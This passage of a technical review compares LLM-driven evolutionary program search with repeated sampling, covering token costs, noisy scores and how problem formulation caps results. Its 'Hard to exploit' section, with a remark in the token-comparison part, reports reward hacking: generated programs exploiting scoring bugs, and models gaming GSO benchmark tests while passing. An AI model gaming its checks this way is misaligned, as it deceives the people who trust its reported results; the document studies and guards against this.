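1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average wait for a success is 1/p samples. With p = 1/10,000, for example, 10,000 samples succeed 63% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. The same formula applies to whole search runs. FunSearch's search in eight dimensions, which succeeded in 4 of 140 runs, would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance.

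Now suppose that a solution needs two separate improvements, and that each turns up in 1% of samples, independently of the other. Repeated sampling has to find both in the same program. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, so it takes 10,000 tries on average. A loop with selection can find the first improvement after about 100 tries, put that program in the prompt, and find the second after about 100 more. That makes 200 tries, or about 150 if either improvement can come first. For k improvements of probability p each, the comparison is

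(1/p)ᵏ tries for repeated sampling, against k/p for stepwise selection.

With three improvements at 1% each, repeated sampling needs a million tries and stepwise selection needs 300.

This calculation assumes that the score rises after the first improvement and that the model preserves that improvement while adding the second. If the score rises only when both are present, selection doesn't favor a program with just one, and the loop loses its advantage. Selection can do harm when the first gain leads to a dead end, because every later prompt then starts from the wrong program. This problem, which independent samples don't have, is one reason FunSearch uses islands and Eureka uses restarts.

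Selection's advantage also vanishes when the improvements are easy. If each appears in half of all samples, both methods need about four tries. Improvements are also not always independent, because a model that has learned the right method may write all of it at once. If half the programs with the first improvement also contain the second, repeated sampling needs 200 tries instead of 10,000.

### Turning selection off

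The papers on all three systems compare each system with a version that never builds on its own results. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, this version of FunSearch kept using the user's original prompt, so the model only ever received the starting function. It never found the full admissible set I(15, 10) in five runs, and even after more than two million programs, its sets were much smaller on average than the full system's.

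Ma and colleagues sampled 32 rewards from Eureka's first prompt and compared the best with the result of two rounds of 16. The single batch scored lower on both of their benchmarks, and they call the evolutionary search "indispensable". But the test covers only two of Eureka's five rounds. It also removes both selection and feedback, because the second-round prompt contains the winning reward and a training report. Scores dropped when they shortened that report, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the feedback.

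In *Evolution of Heuristics* (EoH), the evolutionary loop beat repeated sampling with about a fifth as many queries. With GPT-3.5, EoH used 0.66% too many bins after about 2,000 queries, while the best of 10,000 independent samples used 2.44% too many. That sample still beat the textbook best-fit rule, which used about 4% too many, so the model could improve on the rule in a single attempt.

The broadest early test is part of a study by Zhang and colleagues that compared FunSearch with EoH on four problems. The study also included ReEvo and the minimal loop with a population of one, and it covered nine language models, from UniXcoder (0.3 billion parameters) to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

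To test a model without a loop, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the problem and a starting heuristic and asked for new heuristics up to 100,000 times. As the number of queries grew, the top-ranked heuristics improved steadily on average, but the single best one barely improved. The minimal loop achieved a better average result with 500 queries, and its results varied much less. They also drew 10,000 samples from each of the other models, and concluded that generating heuristics without a search is not enough for these problems.

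Their averages include many heuristics that a user would discard, since only the best one matters in practice. Still, the best heuristic stagnated, as the formula predicts if the chance of finding a much better one in a single attempt is close to zero. The minimal loop also succeeded, which shows that the benefit doesn't depend on a large population.

### ShinkaEvolve against two simple baselines

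By 2025 the loops had become much more elaborate. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs with few samples. It keeps several islands, balances score against variety when it picks parents, and shows the model several earlier programs at once. It also rejects candidates that are too similar to old ones, switches between language models, and often asks for an edit instead of a complete program.

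*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two simpler methods. The first is repeated sampling. The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and adds them and their scores to the next prompt. It starts again from scratch after ten rounds. The loop doesn't select programs by score, but the model can see which of the three scored best and may build on that one.

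They gave each method $20 of model calls per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. The table separates wins from ties and adds their results from two other fields.

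| Test | Budget | Compared with | Repeated sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
| 10 combinatorial problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 wins | 8 wins |
| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |

On the mathematical problems, plain repeated sampling lost more often than it won. Both of its wins came on problems where every method at this budget fell well short of the best known answer. One was the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Repeated sampling reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, but mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592. Sequential conditioned sampling did better. It beat repeated sampling on four problems, tied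 on three and lost on two, and it equalled AlphaEvolve's result on the Heilbronn problem.

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. For repeated sampling, they estimated the chance of success at smaller budgets from a single pool of 2,000 programs. If c of the n programs in the pool are good enough, a random choice of k includes at least one of them with probability

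1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With two good programs in 2,000, for example, a budget of 1,000 succeeds 75% of the time. By this kind of estimate, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve across the whole range of budgets up to $20. They were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem against about ten, because many of their programs can run in parallel.

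The combinatorial problems come from ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation tasks that need good heuristics. The baselines' clear win surprised Gideoni and colleagues. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve's edits waste part of a small budget, or that ShinkaEvolve commits to poor directions early because it works through programs one after another. Fifty programs is very few for a system with several islands and an archive, so the result may not hold for longer searches.

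The results were different in the machine learning competitions, where a program has to train a model on real data. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both baselines repair their programs until they worked. Even then, repeated sampling usually lost to AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, while sequential conditioned sampling did slightly better than AIDE. Building on earlier programs clearly mattered here, though selecting them by score apparently did not.

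### What a hint in the prompt is worth

The prompt can also distort comparisons between search methods. In ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing task, the goal is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The standard prompt includes a page of advice, such as using circles of different sizes, placing larger ones in the centre, and the name of a suitable optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in 3 of 3 runs with this prompt and in 1 of 3 with a plain description of the task.

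With only six runs, four successes would be split this way one time in five even if the prompt made no difference. Further tests by Gideoni and colleagues make it more plausible that the prompt has an effect, though not always a helpful one. The same advice made both baselines slightly worse, lowering repeated sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential conditioned sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct that system's typical mistakes. In an earlier experiment, repeated sampling found ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 samples when given a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres.

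Researchers who give their own system a well-tuned prompt and compare it with a rival's published score can mistake a better prompt for a better search. Gideoni and colleagues found that changing a problem's mathematical formulation can matter even more.

They also cite a later study of computer-checked proofs, a field with larger budgets. In that study, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve even at hundreds of dollars per experiment. However, the study's main system uses selection. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes it as an evolutionary search that keeps a population of unfinished proofs and has language models rate them. The system resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

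### Remembering only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, propose a simple baseline that also uses selection, keeping only the best program so far. In each round the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. This is the minimal loop of Zhang and colleagues, but with a large batch of new programs per round instead of one. They compared it with repeatedly sampling edits to the original program, using the same number of model responses and three runs per method.

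On circle packing, only versions of this loop reached the top score. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which concerns how little a function and its complement can overlap when one is shifted, repeated sampling had a good average, but none of its runs matched the loop's best. The third problem is to find a set of integers with many different differences but few different sums, and the methods tied at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the starting program, which searches only integers below 250. The best known sets are sparse and include integers in the millions, so small edits to that program may never produce anything close to them.

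They then tried to improve the loop on the minimum-overlap problem. They showed the model several good programs, added varied ones, split the search into 64 subpopulations, and reported each program's printed output. None of these changes significantly improved the results, and most made them worse. The evidence for each problem comes from a different small open model, so it is unclear how far the finding extends.

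The loop also set a record for circle packing among published methods, in less than five hours on eight GPUs. The new sum of radii, 2.6359830849, exceeds the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth. Different systems now reach nearly the same packing, so circle packing is no longer much use for comparing the best searches.

A much smaller test supports the same conclusion as Beck's comparison with repeated sampling. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote control programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. The evolutionary search used 16 for an initial population and 48 for 12 rounds of changes. It kept improving throughout, whereas prompting without evolution improved little after the first few proposals.

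*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simple and elaborate selection. The researchers tested 30 versions of the search procedure on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline always edits the best program so far. They added the parts of two larger systems to it one at a time, including the islands and archive of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

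The strongest version edits the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. To measure consistency, Gupta and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of baseline runs and counted how often a version did better on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The strongest version did so 91% of the time, but after a correction for the number of versions tested, that result could easily be luck (p = 0.68). The complete OpenEvolve design came last, at 3%. Some additions helped with particular models and problems, so Gupta and colleagues recommend tuning the search procedure for each task.

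They also applied selection to whole runs. A run's score halfway through usually predicted its final score well, so they started 12 runs with different procedures and cut the number to five, two and one after each quarter. This costs as much as five complete runs, because

(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × ¼ = 5.

The average score rose from 84.35% for five baseline runs to 85.75%. About 87% of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

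### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Beck's and Gupta's comparisons give each method the same number of model responses, which is fair only if all responses take the same amount of compute. Repeated sampling prompts the model with just the task, while a search adds earlier programs, which tend to grow longer during the run. The search system may also make extra calls to repair a program or plan the next step.

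Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared the tokens used per candidate by three search systems and by independent sampling on five tasks. They ran each system 40 times for 200 steps on every task with GPT-5 mini, and drew 8,000 independent samples per task. A search candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, a search candidate used almost six times as many tokens as an independent sample.

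The table shows the best score from the search divided by the best score from repeated sampling. Each range covers the three systems, and 1.00 means that search and repeated sampling did equally well. The last column repeats the comparison with both methods using the same number of tokens, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the others.

| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, other model |
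|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Sending data between cloud sites | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, the search won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons at equal tokens. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of such systems is often "an accounting artifact", but their figures only partly support this. Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal candidates lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, so the search had a small lead on most tasks to begin with. Removing programs that exploited faults in the scoring functions made a much larger correction, as one of these programs had produced a ratio of 5.06.

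A small percentage can also be a large improvement. A circle packing 4% below the record has a sum of radii of about 2.53. AlphaEvolve's published result raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, a gain of less than 0.1%. A method that stops 4% short has failed for someone who wants a new mathematical result, but a company scheduling its servers might accept that shortfall if the answer takes fewer samples to find.

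The comparison may also understate what a longer search can do. The searches were still improving when they ended, whereas doubling the number of independent samples at the end improved results by at most 3.6% on any task and not at all on circle packing. Oved and colleagues therefore describe their margins as lower bounds.

If a search candidate costs six times as much as an independent sample, the 200 candidates in the two-step example cost as much as 1,200 samples, and selection's advantage falls from 50-fold to about eightfold. More generally, finding two improvements, each with probability p, costs as much as 12/p independent samples with stepwise selection and 1/p² with repeated sampling. Selection is therefore cheaper only when p is below 1/12, or about 8%.

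The older results hold up fairly well under this correction. In the EoH experiment, repeated sampling had five times as many queries as EoH, which nearly makes up for a sixfold difference in price. Zhang and colleagues gave repeated sampling 200 times as many queries as the minimal loop, far more than needed to offset any plausible difference in price.

Search systems can also reduce the extra cost. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asks for several different programs in one call, so that they share a prompt. If the prompt costs five units and each program costs one, five separate calls cost 5 × (5 + 1) = 30 units, while a single call for five programs costs about 5 + 5 = 10. TurboEvolve asks for up to seven programs when the search stalls and fewer when it is making steady progress. Yang and colleagues report better and more stable results than their baselines at equal API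 cost.

### More runs or longer runs

A budget of 8,000 candidates allows 8,000 runs of one step (repeated sampling), one run of 8,000 steps (a single long search), or anything in between. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) looked for the best split in an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, based on the same kind of experiment, and found no general rule.

With a tenth of the full budget, the system EvoX did best on the task of serving language models with 4 runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Even with the full budget, EvoX did not improve on this task after 60 steps, so the remaining candidates were better used on new runs.

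The number of runs also changed which system scored highest. On the task of sending data between cloud sites, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three systems for a single run and the highest for the best of 40. Its results presumably vary more, which helps when a user can keep the best of many runs. This weakens any ranking based on one run per problem, including the comparison between ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines.

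### Stronger models and expensive scores

Zhang's and Gideoni's results probably disagree partly because they come from different models. GPT-3.5 barely improved its best heuristic in 100,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often got close to the best known answer in a single program. On circle packing, Gemini's best independent sample reached 2.632, 0.15% below the record. A stronger model makes each improvement more likely and more often writes several at once, and both effects help repeated sampling more than stepwise search.

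The experiments don't show a simple trend, however. In the tests by Oved and colleagues, the search helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much more than GPT-5 mini on the same three tasks, with an average ratio of 1.30 at equal tokens. A problem's difficulty for a particular model seems to matter more than the model's general strength. When a model can solve a problem in one attempt, all methods reach the same answer, as they did on two of Gideoni's nine problems. On harder problems, a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, so intermediate steps become useful again. The comparisons from 2026 mostly used small or older models, so they don't show how much selection adds for the strongest current ones.

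Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of both methods by the same proportion, so they don't change which is cheaper. They make more samples affordable, but extra samples help little once the best score has levelled off, as it had for repeated sampling in Oved's tests.

The price of scoring matters more. Let g be the cost of generating an independent sample and e the cost of scoring any candidate. If a search candidate costs 6g to generate, the full cost ratio is

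(6g + e) / (g + e)

When scoring costs almost nothing, the ratio is close to 6, and short prompts give repeated sampling a real advantage. When a score costs 100 times as much as a sample, the ratio is only 1.05. Eureka's scoring is also expensive relative to sampling, so a longer prompt adds almost nothing to its total cost.

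## What a scoring function must provide

Every method compared so far, including repeated sampling, needs a scoring function to pick the best candidate. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives three conditions under which FunSearch works best. The problem needs an efficient evaluator. The score should be "rich", measuring degrees of improvement and not just success or failure. A person must be able to write a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve. Later systems that evolve whole programs have relaxed the skeleton condition, but experience with them has shown that a score must also be hard to exploit, low in noise and based on the right test cases.

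Much of this experience comes from AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems and described the failures as well as the successes in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Davis had found such an account of failures lacking in the FunSearch paper. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

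### Automatic and cheap

A scoring function must grade thousands of candidates without waiting for a person. The size of a cap set easily meets this requirement. Measuring how well a real robot walks does not, which is one reason DrEureka tested only 16 policies.

The time a loop can spend scoring each candidate depends on how many candidates it needs. FunSearch used millions of samples, so scoring each one had to take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. At 20 minutes each, a million samples would occupy 150 processors for three months, while 5,000 would occupy them for 11 hours. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend hours scoring each one on specialised hardware.

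Research on computer systems suits these loops because a computer can measure the speed or cost of a proposed design. *Let the Barbarians In*, a SIGOPS blog post by a Berkeley team, describes tests of three open-source search systems on ten such problems. The best results included a 13-fold speedup in load balancing and a 35% saving in cloud scheduling.

When scoring a construction, such as a graph, takes very little compute, the language model becomes the bottleneck. A conventional program could check millions of graphs for the price of one call to the model. Georgiev and colleagues solved this by evolving programs that search for a construction. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of checks.

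Each new program starts from the best construction found so far. This favours broad exploration early in a run and fine adjustments later. It also means that a program's score depends on when the loop tested it, and the last program may be useless without the ones before it. This would be a problem for a company that wants a reusable rule, but not for a mathematician who only wants the construction.

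### Graded, not just pass or fail

The FunSearch paper uses MAX-SAT as its example of a problem with a suitable score. The task is to set each variable to true or false so as to satisfy as many clauses (conditions such as "a or not b") as possible. An assignment that satisfies 951 of 1,000 clauses is better than one that satisfies 950, so the loop can build on small gains. A proof is either right or wrong, and the researchers considered theorem proving out of scope because they saw no way to score partial proofs informatively enough.

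People can sometimes replace a yes-or-no question with a graded one. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, the record was 592 spheres around a central one. If the score were the number of spheres that fit, nearly all attempts to reach 593 would look equally unsuccessful. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and measured how much they overlapped. With spheres of radius 1, each pair of centres at a distance d less than 2 adds a penalty of 2 − d, so a perfect arrangement has a total of zero. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. AlphaEvolve reached 593 this way.

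The same approach worked for a puzzle about seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each of which must touch all the others. Two of them touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the score was

Σ (2 − distance between axes)², summed over all pairs.

Counting the pairs that touch would also have measured progress, but in much larger steps. With the continuous score, AlphaEvolve brought the total down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. An earlier calculation had taken about four months of processor time for one solution, but it also proved that an exact solution exists.

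A graded score can also help a search move through invalid candidates to reach valid ones. In one problem, the goal was to find a large set of whole numbers up to N in which every pair satisfies a certain rule. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The first term is at most 1, so only valid sets can score above zero. A set with two bad pairs still scores higher than one with 50, whereas the two would tie if every invalid set scored minus infinity.

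A nearly perfect score doesn't mean that a solution is close, or that one exists. Georgiev and colleagues looked for 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points in the plane, with no three on a line and no k forming the corners of a convex polygon. They scored each arrangement by how many such polygons it contained. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve got the number down to one but never to zero. For k = 6, mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points contain a convex hexagon, so one was the best possible score. For k = 7 and k = 8, nobody knows whether zero is possible, and a score of one doesn't prove it either way.

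### Hard to exploit

Searches also find candidates that score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring function. If one candidate in 10,000 does this, a run of 200 candidates has about a 2% chance of including at least one. A run of a million will include about 100, which the search will then use as parents. One such program appeared in Oved's comparison of search with repeated sampling.

Some exploits depend on a bug that makes the scoring code calculate the intended quantity incorrectly. This happened with the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. They wanted a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, and their code estimated the overlap by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions for which the estimate was wrong, and these got impossibly high scores. For example, if a program estimated the area under a curve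 from its height at ten points, a curve with narrow spikes at those points would seem to have a large area even though its true area was close to zero. The researchers write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, a format that had worked on similar problems.

The researchers encountered another exploit when searching for a convex polygon in which each corner is equally far from four others. The first version of the score accepted distances that matched to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot. The researchers then scaled every polygon to the same overall size and divided the error by the square of the shortest side. Shrinking that side from 0.1 to 0.001 now made the same error count 10,000 times as much. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which each corner is equally far from three others,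 which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

The table shows how the team protected other scores, in some cases as a precaution.

| Problem | Weak point | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Touching cylinders | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit rounding errors | Check that they meet inside a cube of fixed size |
| Points without a convex polygon | Points that are almost on a line can confuse the count | Reject points that are too close together and triangles that are too small |
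| Points that lie on many lines | Rounding can decide whether a point is on a line | Allow only whole-number points and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts |
| Largest sofa that fits around a corner | The sofa can pass through a wall between two checked moments | Count only the area that provably stays inside the corridor |

The third safeguard also rules out some legitimate solutions, because some arrangements of points and lines don't exist on a whole-number grid.

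A fast scoring function with small flaws is less dangerous when a separate, stricter check follows the search. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, describes how AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. The change had to pass robust verification methods before engineers could accept it.

Other exploits arise even when the scoring code has no bugs, because it measures something other than what people want. In the GSO benchmark, for example, language models try to speed up real software. A model succeeds if its change keeps the program correct and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speedup. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the tests and still passed. The benchmark's developers have since added a detector that compares each change with written criteria. Similarly, Eureka's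 score for a running robot measured its speed and ignored how it moved.

Recalculating the score with a more accurate method can tell the two apart. The irregular functions would lose their high scores, so better arithmetic can fix that kind of score. The fast robot would be just as fast, so people would need to decide what else they care about besides speed.

### Low in noise

Suppose that 100 candidates each answer 30 questions, and that every one of them has a true accuracy of 50%. Their scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

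√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9.1 percentage points.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, the winner will score about 50 + 2.5 × 9.1 ≈ 73%, although it is no better than the rest. It will score about 50% on new questions.

Noise can also hide real progress. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that a single candidate with a true accuracy of 60% gets the highest score among the 100.

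| Questions per candidate | Standard deviation | Typical best score if all are at 50% | Chance that a 60% candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 73% | 10% |
| 90 | 5.3 points | 63% | 30% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 57% | 80% |

In a loop, the program that won by luck also becomes a parent. If the loop replaces its best program only when a new one scores higher, it can get stuck, because even a better program will rarely beat the lucky score of 73%. Scoring the current best program again from time to time would prevent this.

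Gideoni and colleagues found this selection effect in searches for *agentic scaffolds*, programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. They compared ShinkaEvolve, repeated sampling and ADAS, another system that uses a model to design scaffolds. Each search selected a scaffold using the 2024 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions per year, and tried each question three times. The researchers then tested the selected scaffold on the 2025 questions. They also included a simple handwritten scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

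All the searched scaffolds did worse than this majority vote on the 2025 questions. The majority vote's accuracy fell by about five percentage points between the two years, probably because the 2025 questions were harder, while the scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10. Luck can explain the remaining difference. According to Gideoni and colleagues, it would take more than 60 attempts per question to reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 points. That deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it would be about 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 points. The top scorer among 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about five points above its true accuracy.

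When the researchers scored the winning scaffolds again with ten attempts per question, the difference between ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold found by repeated sampling. Without the repeated tests, someone could have mistaken a lucky score for evidence of a better search method.

Testing every scaffold 60 times would be too expensive, since a single evaluation typically costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend a staged test, or *evaluation cascade*, which gives every scaffold a cheap test and repeats it more often for the top 20%. With three attempts per question in the first stage and ten more in the second, the average is

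3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 attempts,

half the cost of giving every scaffold ten. The first stage must still be accurate enough to keep good candidates. In the example with 100 candidates, the one with 60% accuracy would miss the top 20 about 40% of the time after 30 questions, but only about 15% of the time after 90.

They also changed the final selection, preferring the scaffold most likely to beat all its rivals when each runs once. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses, so they would choose the first. That makes sense for someone who will run the scaffold once and needs a dependable result, but a user who runs it many times may care more about the average.

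With both changes, repeated sampling found a scaffold that clearly beat the earlier ones. It did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which is the simplest way to use the ten calls per question that each scaffold was allowed.

### How the formulation sets the ceiling

The scoring function also determines what counts as a possible answer. For example, it might accept a list of circles, a set of vectors or three numbers. If X is the set of answers it accepts and S(x) is the score of an answer x, then no program p can do better than the best answer in X:

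F(p) ≤ max S(x) over all x in X.

A better search can get closer to this ceiling but can't raise it.

Gideoni and colleagues tested this with an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms, which describe a function as a mixture of waves. For a function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For suitable functions, the product of A(f) and the same distance for its Fourier transform can't be smaller than a constant C. Nobody knows the exact value of C, but every suitable function gives an upper bound on C, so the search looks for a function with a small product.

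Earlier work had built these functions from four components, each a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, so the search only had to choose their weights. Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, and so did ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines, each on a budget of $20.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight components, which raised the maximum degree of the polynomials from 12 to 28. In its usual form, the degree-28 polynomial would have a leading coefficient of 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Such large numbers cause rounding errors, so the researchers rescaled each polynomial to have a leading coefficient of 1. With the same budget, all three methods found a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

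They also tried the reverse, making other problems more restrictive. In the circle-packing problem, they limited every radius to 0.1, so the 26 radii couldn't add up to more than 2.6, which is below the record of 2.636. All three methods stopped at 2.514. In a problem that asks for a step function, a limit of ten steps reduced the best result from 0.896 to 0.868.

Georgiev and colleagues instead used a function with 50,000 steps on that problem, which raised the bound to 0.961. The number of steps accounts for only part of the gain, because AlphaEvolve also ran for longer and arrived at gradient-based methods, which work well here. Georgiev and colleagues expect even more steps to raise the bound further.

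The ceiling matters most when the search can reach it. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, the baselines and ShinkaEvolve stopped far below 593, so allowing more kinds of answer would not have been the most urgent change. Restricting the choice can help in such cases. FunSearch made its largest gains on cap sets after people had limited the search to symmetric sets, which lowered the theoretical ceiling but made good answers much easier to find. A larger space can also cause numerical instability, which is why Gideoni and colleagues stopped at eight components.

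In all these examples, people chose the formulation. Cheng (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, expects researchers in computer systems to spend more of their time formulating problems as AI takes over algorithm design. This need not take long; Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve.

### Representative of the instances that matter

A good score on one kind of instance may not carry over to others, as with FunSearch's packing rules. The obvious remedy is to score candidates on more varied instances. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for every size of a problem, they scored each program by its average score over many sizes.

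Even then, a program may do poorly on some inputs. In a problem about overlapping triangles, AlphaEvolve adapted a known construction for powers of two to all values of n. Its results became noticeably worse just above each power of two. The researchers saw these jumps in a graph and asked for a program without them, which AlphaEvolve produced.

An average can hide serious failures. Suppose one rule is 2% worse than the optimum on each of 100 inputs, while another is 1% worse on 99 inputs and 50% worse on the last. The second has the better average, at 1.49%, but a network operator might well prefer the first.

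In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues score heuristics by their worst result. They tested this on a rule that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The rule sends small demands along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the large ones. It is fast, but the small demands can fill up links that the large ones need. The researchers used an analysis tool to find inputs on which the rule does especially badly, and gave these inputs to a FunSearch loop. The resulting heuristics did better on other difficult inputs than heuristics from a normal FunSearch run.

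The full system, Robusta, also divides the difficult inputs into groups and develops a heuristic for each. For inputs with a few large demands and many small ones, it wrote a rule that handles the large demands first. An operator can look at the traffic before choosing a rule, or run several and keep the best result. Robusta uses a language model to turn explanations of the failures into suggestions for the next heuristic.

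Karimi and colleagues report that Robusta's worst-case performance was about 28 times better than FunSearch's, with a better average and no loss of speed. On a larger network than the one used in the search, the worst shortfall from the optimum fell from 46% to 27%. These results come from a single routing problem. The analysis tool also needs a mathematical model of each heuristic, and language models couldn't write one for the new heuristics, so the difficult inputs all came from an analysis of Microsoft's original rule. A new heuristic may have weaknesses on other inputs, so its true worst case could be worse than its score.

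One way around this is to let the test instances evolve too. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, present ASRO, which keeps one collection of heuristics and another of programs that generate test instances. The score for a heuristic s and a generator g is

U(s, g) = the average gap between s and a reference solution on instances from g.

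ASRO searches for heuristics that make this number small and generators that make it large. In each of eight rounds, it scores every heuristic-generator pair and finds the mixture of generators that is hardest for the current heuristics. It then uses an EoH-style search to write a new heuristic that does well against this mixture, and a new generator that is hard for the best mixture of heuristics. Both collections keep their old members, so a new heuristic must still handle earlier tests. The training data always includes a small share of ordinary instances.

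In one packing run, a generator produced lists that were easy to pack at first but later left many small, unusable gaps. The next heuristic accepted some looser fits early in the list to leave more options for placing later items.

Ke and colleagues compared ASRO with EoH trained only on ordinary instances, and both used the same kind of program search. The table gives the average percentage gap from the reference solution.

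| Test instances | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, Weibull sizes | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Packing, Falkenauer's T set | 12.11 | 7.11 |
| Packing, Hard28 set in random order | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Packing, Hard28 set with smallest items first | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| Tours of 100 random cities | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Tours from TSPLIB, up to 200 cities | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Tours from TSPLIB, 501 to 1,000 cities | 3.40 | 1.43 |
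| Tours from TSPLIB, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |

ASRO's largest gain over EoH came when the smallest items arrived first, where EoH did no better than best fit. ASRO also did better on the kinds of instances that EoH had trained on, so its robustness didn't weaken its results there. It needs more computation, but it still did better when both methods had the same amount of time.

Training EoH on a fixed mixture of clustered, ring-shaped and other maps improved its results. Letting the heuristic and the generator compete without keeping their predecessors also helped, but neither change matched ASRO. More varied instances explain part of ASRO's gain, and the stored opponents seem to add to it.

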